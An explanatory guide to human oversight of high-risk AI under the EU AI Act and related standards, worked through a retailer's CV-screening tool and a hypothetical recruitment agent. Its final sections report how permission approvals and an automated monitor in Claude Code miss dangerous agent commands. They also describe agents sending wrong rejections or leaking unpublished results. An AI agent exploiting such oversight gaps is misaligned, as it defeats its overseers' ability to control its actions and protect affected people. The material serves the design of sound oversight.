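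The right decision may also be unclear. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of a hiring tool sets a fairness threshold that any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the ratio is 75%, below the threshold. Yet an overseer might reasonably accept the list, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold, and courts have relied more on context than on such statistics. An authority would struggle to prove that this overseer trusted the tool too much.

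Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a strict duty might also lead providers to protect themselves by designing systems that encourage people to overrule the output too often. Applicants whom the tool had ranked correctly could then lose out.

### Penalties when either side fails

If the tool hides low-ranked applicants or gives no usable explanation of its scores, the software company has probably breached Article 14, and the retailer cannot fix the design by training its recruiters. If the tool is well designed but the retailer assigns it to a trainee who has no authority to overrule it, the retailer has breached Article 26. Both companies can be at fault over the same rejected applicant. If the retailer has reason to think the tool poses a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the tool and report the problem.

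Providers and deployers face the same maximum fine, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives as €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and since the Omnibus also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the lower figure applies. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small software company with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000. The Omnibus also extended these fines to breaches of Article 25(4), so a company that supplies a model without making the required written agreement can now be fined too.

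These are upper limits, and member states can also provide for warnings and other measures. When authorities set a fine, they consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, what the company did to limit the harm, and whether the company reported the breach itself. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request is a separate offence, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public employment office that neglects oversight may face a smaller penalty than a private recruiter, or none.

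## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require on oversight and incidents?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI, choose measures against them, and find the cause when it fails to meet a requirement. Human oversight can be one of those measures, but none of the standard's 38 reference controls is specifically about it. Several controls concern incidents, including one on telling users about them. An organisation can be certified to the standard and still lack much of what the AI Act requires.

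### Clauses, controls and the Statement of Applicability

An organisation that claims conformity must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's context (4), leadership (5), planning (6), support (7), operation (8), performance evaluation (9) and improvement (10). Clauses 5.3 and 7.2 matter most for an overseer. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for relevant roles and tell the organisation who has them. Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to make sure that people whose work affects its AI are competent. If the retailer claims conformity and makes a recruiter the overseer of its CV-screening tool, it must meet both clauses.

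Annex A lists the 38 controls in nine groups, from AI policy to customers. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a device or a routine check. Annex B gives guidance for each control under the same number, so B.3.2 explains how to carry out A.3.2.

Under clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation chooses measures for its own risks before it consults the controls in Annex A. Suppose the retailer finds that the CV tool might rank applicants lower because of career gaps. It estimates how likely this is and how it would affect the applicants, society and the retailer, then compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept. If the risk is too high, it chooses a measure, such as having a recruiter read a sample of low-ranked CVs every week. It then compares its measures with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing. The comparison might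 show that rejected applicants have no way to report a problem, which is the subject of control A.8.3. Designated managers must approve the resulting plan and accept any remaining risk.

The organisation records its choices in a **Statement of Applicability**, which lists every control it considers necessary and its reasons for including or excluding controls. The retailer could reasonably exclude A.7.6, on data preparation, because it only uses the tool and prepares no training data. It can also add its own controls, such as the weekly sample. According to ISO/IEC, the Statement must also reflect all the risks the organisation has identified and the controls against them.

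A customer therefore learns more from the Statement than from the certificate. A retailer that wants to know how the software company manages its tool should ask to see the Statement. But the company only has to make its necessary controls available to outsiders "as appropriate", so it may show just part of the document.

### Which controls bear on human oversight?

Human oversight is evidently spread across ISO/IEC 42001. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a crosswalk between its AI risk management framework and the final draft of the standard. The crosswalk lists all 38 controls by number and title, and no title mentions human oversight. NIST matches its framework's item on human oversight processes with three controls: A.6.1.3 on responsible design and development, A.6.2.7 on technical documentation, and A.8.2 on information for users. For a related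 item, on people's roles in overseeing AI, it lists a partly different set that includes human resources (A.4.6) and objectives for responsible use (A.9.3).

Control A.8.4 is "Communication of incidents". A consultant's checklist that titles it "human oversight" is wrong, and its other entries need checking too. Even the NIST crosswalk has a few slips. For example, it titles B.3.2 "Management review inputs", although B.3.2 is the guidance on roles and responsibilities, according to ISO/IEC's own note to clause 5.3.

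Human oversight does appear in the guidance in Annex B. For example, the guidance on A.9.3 suggests having people check a system's outputs, with authority to override them. Annex B is "normative", which would usually make it binding, but clause 6.1.3 only obliges the organisation to *consider* the guidance. An auditor can ask whether the retailer considered human reviewers, but would have a weak case for failing the retailer if it had good reasons to decide against them.

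Five controls cover most of the oversight in daily use. The standard does not list evidence for each control, so the examples of what an auditor might look at are only illustrations.

**A.3.2, AI roles and responsibilities.** The organisation defines and allocates the roles it needs for AI. For the CV tool, the retailer would name the overseer, a deputy, and whoever may stop the tool. An auditor could read the role description and then ask the recruiter what they would do if the rankings looked wrong. The description is of little use if the recruiter doesn't know they may stop the tool.

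**A.6.2.6, AI system operation and monitoring.** The organisation documents what a system needs while it is running, including performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The software company might set a threshold for how far rankings may shift after an update. An auditor would look at the threshold and what staff did the last time a shift exceeded it.

**A.9.2, Processes for responsible use of AI systems.** The organisation writes down how its staff should use AI, for example who approves a new tool and what they must check first. An auditor could pick one tool and ask to see its approval.

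**A.9.3, Objectives for responsible use of AI system.** The organisation sets the aims that those processes serve. The retailer might decide that no applicant should be rejected because of a ranking alone. An auditor could then check this by asking who read the CVs of ten rejected applicants.

**A.9.4, Intended use of the AI system.** The organisation makes sure that people use the system for its intended purpose and according to its documentation. An auditor could compare the tool's manual with a list of the vacancies the retailer used it to fill. If the manual covers only sales assistants and the list includes an accountant, the retailer has used the tool outside its documentation. This control closely resembles the deployer's duty under Article 26(1) of the AI Act to follow the provider's instructions.

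Together these controls can produce good oversight, but only if the organisation sets itself demanding objectives. If the retailer's only objective is to fill vacancies faster, the recruiter could meet it with superficial checks. Even a recruiter who approves every list still formally counts as a control. ISO/IEC notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

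### Which controls bear on incidents?

| Control | What the organisation has to do | What an auditor might look at |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | Give people a way to raise concerns about the organisation's own role with an AI system. | Whether staff know about the channel, and what happened to earlier reports. |
| A.6.2.8 AI system recording of event logs | Decide when a system keeps logs, which must include the time it is in use. | The logs for a day the auditor chooses. |
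| A.8.3 External reporting | Enable outsiders to report harm from the system. | The form or address for applicants, and who reads the messages. |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Have a documented plan for telling users about incidents. | The plan, the contact list, and the messages sent after the last incident. |
| A.10.2 Allocating responsibilities | Divide responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. | Which company has to investigate a wrong ranking under the contract. |
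| A.10.3 Suppliers | Make sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. | Checks before the purchase, and how the supplier dealt with reported faults. |
| A.10.4 Customers | Take its customers' needs and expectations into account. | Complaints from customers and what changed as a result. |

A.8.3 covers reports that come in from outside the organisation, such as a complaint from an applicant. NIST accordingly matches it with feedback processes that let users and affected communities report problems and appeal against outcomes. The title of A.8.3 is easily misread as referring to reports that the organisation sends to an authority. A duty to inform an authority fits better under A.8.5, "Information for interested parties", which has the organisation work out what it must report and to whom.

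A.8.4 concerns the users of a system, which for the software company are the retailer and its other customers. They need to know quickly if an update has distorted the rankings, but the control sets no deadline. An auditor might accept a plan to write to customers within a month if the company can justify it, but that would be little help to a retailer that rejects applicants every day.

For A.3.3, the Annex B guidance is unusually concrete. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the public draft of the European standard EN 18286, contains an adapted version, under which people should be able to report confidentially, anonymously or both. The staff who receive reports should be qualified, have the power to investigate and resolve them, and be able to take them to management in good time. Both the people who report and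 those who investigate should be protected from reprisals. This could matter a great deal to a recruiter who needs someone else to turn to after twice telling their manager that women returning from parental leave have disappeared from the lists, and being told to get on with hiring.

The supplier controls matter because one fault can involve several companies. If the software company runs its tool on another developer's language model, a change to that model could alter the rankings even if the software company hasn't changed its own code. NIST matches A.10.2 and A.10.3 with contingency plans for failures in other companies' high-risk data or systems. If a contract stated who must warn whom and who can restore the previous version, the companies would not have to argue about it while the fault was putting applicants at a disadvantage.

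### Nonconformity and corrective action

Clause 10.2 covers nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement of the standard or of the organisation's own procedures.

Nonconformities and AI incidents only partly overlap. If the retailer's procedure requires staff to read a sample of low-ranked CVs each week and nobody has read one since June, the retailer has a nonconformity even if every ranking was fair. If the tool harms applicants although everybody followed the procedures, there is an incident but perhaps no nonconformity, and the retailer should ask whether its risk assessment was good enough.

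When the organisation finds a nonconformity, it must first control and correct it and deal with the consequences. For the missed samples, a recruiter could read the overdue CVs, and the retailer could invite any good applicants it had overlooked. Next the organisation looks for the cause and checks whether the same thing has happened, or could happen, elsewhere. If the recruiter who read the samples had left in June and nobody had taken over the task, for example, the retailer would check whether that person's other duties had lapsed too.

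A **corrective action** removes the cause of a problem so that it doesn't come back. Naming a deputy and adding the task to the handover list would probably qualify, but reading the overdue CVs wouldn't, because the next departure would create the same gap. The organisation must later review whether the action worked and, if necessary, change its AI management system. It keeps records of the nonconformity, its response and the results.

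If these records always list "human error" as the cause and "staff reminded" as the action, an auditor can infer that the organisation probably isn't looking for causes. A complete absence of nonconformities may only mean that nobody checks.

Clause 10.2 has no time limits and does not require the organisation to notify an authority. It is useful for learning from a failure, but it does not cover what the recruiter should do in the first hour of an incident.

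### What does a certified organisation still lack under the AI Act?

The main gap is that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation, while the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 14, apply to each system. The auditor checks whether the software company has a sound process for design and development, and may never look at the screen the recruiter uses.

ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company decide more than the Act does. Under the standard, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can exclude a control if it gives reasons. Under the Act, a provider can adapt oversight measures to the risk but cannot leave out human oversight of a high-risk system.

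A certified company can't ignore the Act, since its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets it decide which requirements of authorities and other interested parties it will address through its AI management system. The company might handle the Act in a separate compliance programme that the certification auditors barely examine.

A certified provider of a high-risk system may therefore still have to carry out the conformity assessment, complete the technical documentation the Act requires and set up monitoring of the system after sale. It also needs a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The plan under A.8.4 doesn't cover this reporting, because it is for communicating incidents to users.

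The European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 does not appear to change what a provider must prove to an authority. The European version lacks an Annex ZA, the annex that links a harmonised standard's clauses to the law, so it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. National standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, which may make the standard better known in Europe.

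### Why was EN 18286 written, and what does it cover?

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented policies and procedures that keep their systems compliant. The Commission did not consider ISO/IEC 42001 suitable for this purpose, and comparing definitions helps explain why.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative, so a late product launch and a rejected applicant both count as risks. In CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft of EN 18286, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. The draft defines "quality" as compliance with regulatory requirements and leaves out the customer expectations included in ISO 9001. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess consequences for individuals and society. A company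 can weigh those consequences against its own objectives, but it cannot do the same with the Act's requirements for protecting people.

Much of a certified provider's work remains useful. An annex maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft's rules on nonconformities adapt clause 10.2, adding an explicit step in which the provider determines a problem's extent and severity. The annex shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the clause on operation and control, which includes monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. A provider that is already certified should probably start with these parts.

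Some of the additions would help with faults like the one in the CV tool. Under the draft, the provider defines in advance what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, which can be a single event, a series of events over a period, or a gradual shift in performance. The disappearance of women with career gaps would show up only in a series of events. If the software company cannot detect such faults without the retailer, its instructions must include appropriate monitoring requirements where these are necessary to reduce risk. The software company also needs procedures for the retailer to report a serious incident to it and suspend use of the tool.

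However, the draft is weaker than ISO/IEC 42001 on internal reporting of concerns. Under the draft, a provider "can" set up a reporting channel, while an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must have one unless it justifies leaving out A.3.3.

Since 14 October 2026, a provider that follows EN 18286 has had a presumption of conformity with the quality management requirements the standard covers. Digital Policy Alert attributes this to Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October.

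The presumption does not seem to extend to human oversight. In the 2025 draft, the annex on legal coverage lists Article 72 on monitoring after sale, most of Article 17, and one sentence of Article 11 on technical documentation, but not Article 14. The provider must specify human oversight requirements for each system, but the draft leaves the detail to prEN 18229-1, the unfinished standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The published text of EN 18286 may differ from the draft, although CEN-CENELEC also singled out Article 17 when it announced the final version.

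EN 18286 is a standard for providers, and the retailer has no duty under Article 17 unless it becomes a provider. ISO/IEC 42001 may be more useful to a deployer. Its requirements on roles, competence and intended use correspond fairly well to Article 26, and a retailer that takes them seriously will have much of the paperwork an authority is likely to ask for, though it will still have to show that its recruiter notices when the rankings are wrong.

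## How is an oversight arrangement designed?

The provider starts by identifying what could go wrong and how soon the harm would become permanent. It then works out who has to watch the system, what they need to see, and what they must be able to do in response. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the main constraint is how much time people have to read CVs. AI agents are harder to oversee because an agent can take many steps before a person has read about the first.

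### Two draft standards

The European draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page where the UK's standards body, BSI, collects comments, says the draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it concerns the software company behind the CV-screening tool more than the retailer that uses it.

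The standards bodies first planned to cover oversight in Part 1 of the series, together with logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own part. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, still described the earlier plan in February.

The table of contents of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft sold by the German standards body DIN, shows the order of work. The provider identifies risk scenarios, sets a reaction timeframe, and chooses and documents measures. It also specifies how the overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output and bring the system to a safe state. Only the table of contents is free, and it doesn't give the detailed requirements, so the examples and numbers below are illustrations.

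DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. An annex links it to the AI Act, so the draft is evidently meant to become a harmonised standard, but a provider that follows it today gets no presumption of conformity.

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which is also a draft. Its German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. It covers how people control and monitor AI systems, and extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on whether people can control automated AI systems. ISO/IEC intends it for all types of organisation, so the retailer could use it.

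### Identify the risk scenarios

A risk scenario describes one way in which the system could harm someone. "The CV tool may be unfair" is too vague, because it doesn't tell the designer what the overseer should look for. Two more useful scenarios are:

- The tool misreads a CV with two columns and gives a qualified applicant a very low score.
- After an update, applicants with career gaps drop to the bottom of every list.

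A recruiter could discover the first fault from a single file, but would need to compare many applicants to discover the second.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* lists three conditions for detecting a fault: the information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If the CV tool shows only a score of 31, the recruiter has no information about the misreading. If it shows the extracted text next to the original CV, the recruiter can see that "experience: 0 years" doesn't match the nine years in shops listed on the CV. They may still miss the mismatch if the screen shows forty other fields, or misinterpret it if nobody has told them that the tool reads columns poorly.

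The framework includes a worked example in which an AI system scores recorded video interviews for hiring. Poor sound causes transcription errors, more so for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. The hiring manager therefore gets a warning tool that monitors sound quality and the transcription error rate. This is a good design because the tool checks what went into the system, so it can warn the manager even when the score looks normal.

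### Set the reaction timeframe

The **reaction timeframe** is the time an overseer has to notice, decide and act before it is too late to prevent the harm. Oversight can prevent a particular harm only if

**detection + notification + understanding + decision + execution < time until the harm is irreversible**

with both sides counted from the moment the fault occurs.

Suppose the CV tool emails rejections 48 hours after it ranks an applicant, and an automatic check looks for misread CVs every evening at six. The recruiter could still apologise after a wrong rejection, but by then the applicant may have taken another job. In the worst case on a normal weekday, the times are:

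| Stage | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The fault occurs just after one evening's check, and the next check finds it. | 24 |
| Notification | The recruiter sees the alert at nine the next morning. | 15 |
| Understanding | The recruiter works through the alerts and compares the CV with the extracted text. | 3 |
| Decision | The recruiter agrees on a correction with a colleague. | 1 |
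| Execution | The recruiter enters the correction. | 1 |
| **Total** | | **44** |

This leaves four hours to spare. But if the check finds the fault on a Friday evening, the recruiter sees the alert on Monday, after 63 hours instead of 15. The total rises to 92 hours, and the applicant gets the rejection on Saturday. The designer should use the slowest realistic case, because an average would hide this problem. The software company could stop the 48-hour clock at weekends.

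A fault that is visible only across many applicants takes longer to detect, and how much longer depends on how many people apply. Suppose the retailer gets 1,200 applications a day, 60 of them from people with career gaps, and a fifth of those 60 normally reach a shortlist. If the applicants' results are independent, the probability that none of the 60 reaches it on a given day is about one in 650,000, so such a day is almost certainly not bad luck. A smaller company with one applicant with a career gap a day would have to see 14 in a row miss the shortlist before the probability fell below 5%. That takes two weeks, so a chart that is fast enough for the retailer can be too slow for the smaller company.

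Sometimes no person can react fast enough, as with a car's emergency braking. The draft has a clause on cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. In such cases, the designer can delay the system's effects, build in a limit that works without a person, or decide that the system isn't suitable for the task. VDE describes such a limit as a constraint that the system cannot override. Delay is usually the easiest option for a CV tool, since most applicants can wait another day for an answer.

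### Choose the measures

The draft has three categories of oversight measures: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If these terms have their ordinary meanings, a recruiter might read a sample of last week's rejections, respond when the tool flags an application, or watch the rankings as they appear.

Retrospective review is slow, so it suits harm that people can still undo, or faults that would otherwise affect later applicants. Alert-triggered intervention uses people's time efficiently, but those people see only the cases that set off an alert. Continuous monitoring can catch problems that nobody wrote an alert for, as long as the person watching stays attentive.

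AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, prefers a stricter approach and usually recommends human-in-the-loop oversight for high-risk uses, even if there are a great many actions to validate. In its two examples, a doctor validates each insulin dose before the patient takes it, and an official sets each family's amount of financial aid. AESIA does not particularly recommend intervening afterwards, because the effects on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

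None of the titles of the draft's three categories mentions approving every output in advance, although a separate clause on remote biometric identification covers the technical prevention of unreviewed identifications. The guide dates from December 2025, eight months before the draft, and AESIA intends to update it as the standards develop. The guide's advice is sensible for insulin, where a single dose can kill, but following it is a considerable burden for the CV tool.

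### Example: 1,200 applications a day

**Reviewing every application.** If a recruiter spends six minutes on each of the 1,200 applications, the retailer needs 120 hours of work a day, or 16 reviewers who each read 75 CVs in 7.5 hours without a break. The retailer bought the tool to avoid this work. It may be tempted to employ only eight reviewers, which would leave three minutes per CV.

Even 16 careful reviewers could miss the fault that affects people with career gaps. Each sees about four such applicants a day and may find a plausible reason to agree with every low score. They would need to pool their results to notice the pattern.

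If the tool flags 5% of applications (60) as doubtful and a recruiter spends ten minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 10 hours, which two people can manage.

That leaves 1,140 applications that nobody reads. Suppose the tool wrongly puts 48 good applicants near the bottom each day and flags half of them. The recruiters can rescue those 24, but the other 24 get a rejection. How many they can rescue depends on the criteria for flagging. If the tool flags only low-confidence scores, it will miss the applicants it scored wrongly with high confidence. The software company should therefore also make it flag problems with the input, such as a CV with missing dates or in a language the company never tested.

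**Adding a random sample.** The retailer could also have recruiters read a random 40 of the 1,140 unflagged applications each day, which would take four hours at six minutes each. If 24 of the 1,140 are wrongly ranked and the recruiters recognise every error they see, they will find at least one on 58% of days, and almost certainly one within a five-day week. On average, this would help fewer than one applicant a day. The sample is mainly useful for showing that the flags miss errors, so that the software company can correct the flags or the tool.

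The retailer would still need a daily chart comparing how different groups fare to detect the career-gap fault. The chart, the flagged applications and the sample would together make a reasonable arrangement, taking about an eighth of the hours of a full review. Some good applicants would still be wrongly rejected, and the retailer should decide openly whether to accept that and record its decision. If it finds that unacceptable, it needs a better tool or more reviewers.

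### Limit the workload

Reviewing the flagged applications and the sample takes 14 hours a day. Two people working 7.5 hours each would provide 15 hours, but they would do nothing except read CVs. Three reviewers, each limited to five hours of reviewing a day, would also provide 15 hours and would be a better arrangement. The five-hour limit is only an example, and the retailer should adjust it if the reviewers' work gets worse towards the end of a session.

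The arrangement also needs a rule for days when there is too much work. If one reviewer is ill, only 10 hours of review time are left, enough for the flagged applications but not the sample. If an update makes the tool flag 15% of applications instead of 5%, reviewing the flagged ones alone takes 30 hours. A good rule is that no flagged applicant is rejected without review, and that the overseer reports the backlog the same day. Having everyone read faster would be the worst response. A sudden rise in flags may also be a sign that something is wrong with the tool.

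prEN 18229-3 has a clause on overload and conflict, and another on reviewing oversight assignments. The retailer would need such a review if it grew. At 2,000 applications a day, the same arrangement takes almost 21 hours and five reviewers. Nobody may notice that the original three have become too few, because the tool keeps producing rankings as before.

The draft also covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. The software company should tell the retailer what oversight requires, for example about 14 hours for every 1,200 applications and reviewers who have hired shop staff before. The retailer can then work out the real cost before it buys the tool. If the company writes only that "a human should review the results" in the manual, the retailer will probably discover that cost after it has reduced its recruitment team.

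### Assign roles and authority

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three layers of oversight. In its hiring case, the hiring manager checks individual applicants in real time. A technician watches the system's overall performance, including differences between groups. Compliance officers judge whether the problems others report are fairness issues. Each layer reports to the others.

This division suits the CV tool because the recruiter is good at judging applicants but may be bad at judging statistics. But it also creates a new risk, because each of the two designated overseers might leave a problem to the other. The researchers found this when they documented the roles in the hiring case. Their example also lets everyone intervene at their own discretion. It would be safer to agree in advance on what requires action and who must take it.

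For the retailer, the roles might look like this:

| Role | Watches | Can do without asking | Must escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter (the overseer) | Flagged applications and the daily sample | Overrule a ranking, hold rejections, stop the tool | Two similar errors in one day, or a backlog |
| HR analyst | The daily chart of groups and software versions | Hold rejections, stop the tool | A group's shortlist rate that falls by half |
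| Head of recruitment | Escalated problems and staffing | Bring in staff, extend closing dates, restart the tool | Any suspected software fault, to the software company |
| Software company's support team | Reports from all customers | Restore the previous version | A fault that affects several customers, to its management |

Each role also needs a deputy, since a fault can occur while the recruiter is on holiday.

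In the researchers' hiring case, the hiring manager can ignore the AI's assessment of an applicant, but only the technician and the compliance officers can stop the system. The retailer should let the recruiter stop it as well, because an unnecessary stop wastes a few hours, while waiting for permission could lead to hundreds more wrong rejections. Someone under pressure to fill vacancies may want to restart the system too soon, so the head of recruitment should allow a restart only once somebody has found the fault and tested the correction.

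### Disregard, override and reverse

Article 14 mentions disregarding, overriding and reversing an output together, but they are different functions, and the draft has a separate clause for each.

**To disregard** an output is to decide without it. The recruiter reads the CV and ignores the score. The score should then not influence anyone else either. If it stays in the applicant's file, for example, the shop manager who conducts the interview may see it and be influenced by it.

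**To override** an output is to replace it with a different one. For example, the recruiter moves an applicant from place 400 to place 5. The most common technical problem is probably that the tool recalculates the list overnight and moves the applicant back, so the software has to protect human decisions from later updates. AESIA advises recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person took. The software company could later use these records to see which kinds of applicant the recruiters keep moving up, which would help it find the fault.

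**To reverse** an output is to undo it after it has taken effect, for example when the recruiter reopens an application after the rejection has gone out. The recruiter needs to know what the tool did and what followed, such as an email, a deleted file or an interview slot that went to someone else. The software company should have the tool archive applications rather than delete them, and record who was affected by each software version. Otherwise the retailer may know that version 4.2 was faulty but be unable to find the people it rejected.

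Some effects can't be reversed. For example, the vacancy is gone once another person has signed the contract. The designer should identify these effects and put a delay or a human decision before each one.

### Stop safely and continue by hand

The safe state depends on the task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also covers air traffic control, where AI tools predict flight paths and collisions. A controller can switch off a faulty tool, but aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the safe state has to include controllers who can immediately do the work without the tool.

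The CV tool can stop without danger, but the designer still has to decide what happens to work in progress. Some applicants will have a score but no answer yet, and some rejections may already be queued in a separate email system. If the stop button only halts the ranking, those emails will still go out. The software company should test the button on a busy day with all the connected systems running, and measure how long they keep sending messages after someone presses it.

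AESIA recommends that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan so that work can continue. The retailer's plan has to address the backlog that a stop would create. Its three reviewers have 15 hours a day between them, enough to read 150 CVs at six minutes each, which leaves 1,050 unread each day. After a two-day stop, 2,100 applications would be waiting, or 210 hours of work.

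The retailer could prepare for this by training some shop managers to screen CVs, deciding which vacancies are urgent, and extending the closing dates for the rest. Without such a plan, the recruiter will hesitate to use their authority to stop the tool, because they know that doing so would halt hiring in every shop. The head of recruitment will also be tempted to restart the tool before the fault is fixed.

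Reviewers also need to stay able to judge applications themselves. The daily sample helps because it gives them ordinary applications to judge, not only the unusual ones that the tool flags. The sample would be even better practice if they read it before seeing the scores.

### AI agents are the hard case

Suppose the software company replaces its ranking tool with an AI agent that reads each CV, looks up qualifications, writes to applicants and books interviews. If the agent takes ten steps per application at two seconds each, it finishes 12,000 steps in less than seven hours. A recruiter who spent 15 seconds approving each step would need 50 hours, and 15 seconds is hardly enough to understand what the agent is doing.

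*Regulating AI Agents* argues that AI agents are hard to control in the way Article 14(4) presupposes. It questions the paragraph's assumptions that a person can follow the system's relevant behaviour in real time and that the system's actions can technically be halted or reversed.

Both assumptions are doubtful for agents. Agents work at great speed and scale, sometimes together with other agents, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent acts in new situations. A rollback needs a defined safe state, and there may be none after an irreversible action. The article adds that effective oversight can be expensive and can remove the autonomy that makes an agent worth using.

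The argument about kill switches is the weakest part. It applies to an automatic switch, but a recruiter can press a stop button in a situation that nobody foresaw, as long as they notice it in time. The argument about rollbacks is harder to answer. If the agent has sent 300 wrong rejections, the recruiter can apologize but cannot unsend the emails.

#### Approval before risky steps

One response is to let the agent take harmless steps alone but require it to ask a person before risky ones. For example, it could look up a qualification without asking but would need permission to send a rejection. The timing condition is then easy to meet, because the agent waits for the person to decide.

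People tend to approve what an AI agent asks to do, which makes it difficult to rely on their approval for oversight. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is not in itself a failure. But in its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

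A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start with permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its customers don't need constant requests. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and the testing involved programming rather than recruitment. Even so, it seems very unwise to design a system whose safety depends on a recruiter's hundredth click of the day.

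People appear to take more care when the agent asks them to approve something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may often prefer a different method rather than think the plan is dangerous, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. The recruitment agent could therefore present its selection criteria for each vacancy before it starts, then a single list of proposed rejections with reasons at the end of the day. The recruiter would still have to check the list properly, and if it had 900 names, they would again have to review only flagged cases and a random sample.

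#### Automatic checks

Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the agent cannot make progress. The recruitment agent needs a similarly clear escalation rule. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

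In the experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but let 116 through. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

An automated check can't satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system. But it can do the detection and leave the overseer with a few cases that deserve attention. The overseer should still review some of the actions the check allowed, for the same reason the retailer's recruiters read unflagged CVs.

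#### Limits set in advance

A provider can also restrict what the agent can do. The recruitment agent might have no permission to delete applications, change a job description or contact anyone who hasn't applied. These limits work however fast the agent acts, because they don't depend on a person noticing something. Claude Code's automated check similarly has actions it should never approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination.

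Limiting how fast the agent can act also limits how many people a fault can affect. That number is at most the agent's rate of action multiplied by the time people need to notice the fault and stop the agent. If the agent may send 100 rejections an hour and the retailer takes three hours to notice a fault and stop it, no more than 300 applicants get a wrong email. Without the limit, the agent might email every applicant before anyone opens the first alert. The provider can base the limit on the number of wrong rejections the retailer is prepared to correct by hand.

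#### Anticipatory oversight

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* develops this idea into a broader reply. It agrees that following each of an agent's actions would defeat the purpose of using the agent, and that reviewing overall patterns comes too late for some harms. It proposes that a person first write a "normative agenda", which sets out rules, constraints, values and when the agent must hand over to a human. The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's stated reasons, and improves the agenda for next time.

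The idea builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machines. A supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. The more the machine does by itself, the harder it is to monitor, so the supervisor has to do more of their work before and after the task.

The paper's main example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence and handles dozens of messages an hour. She could not approve each reply without losing the benefit of having an agent. Weekly statistics might not show her that it had told a journalist about unpublished results. But she can decide beforehand that the agent must never discuss unpublished work and must forward her every message from a journalist.

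The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which could look as follows for the recruitment agent:

- **Specification:** the recruiter forgets to include career gaps in the agenda.
- **Translation:** the recruiter asks for fair treatment of career gaps, but the software turns this into a rule that covers only parental leave.
- **Compliance:** the rule is correct and the agent breaks it.
- **Inspection:** the logs show the problem, but nobody reads them.

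This helps because each failure has a different cause, and often a different person is responsible for it. Retraining the recruiter would not fix a translation error in the software.

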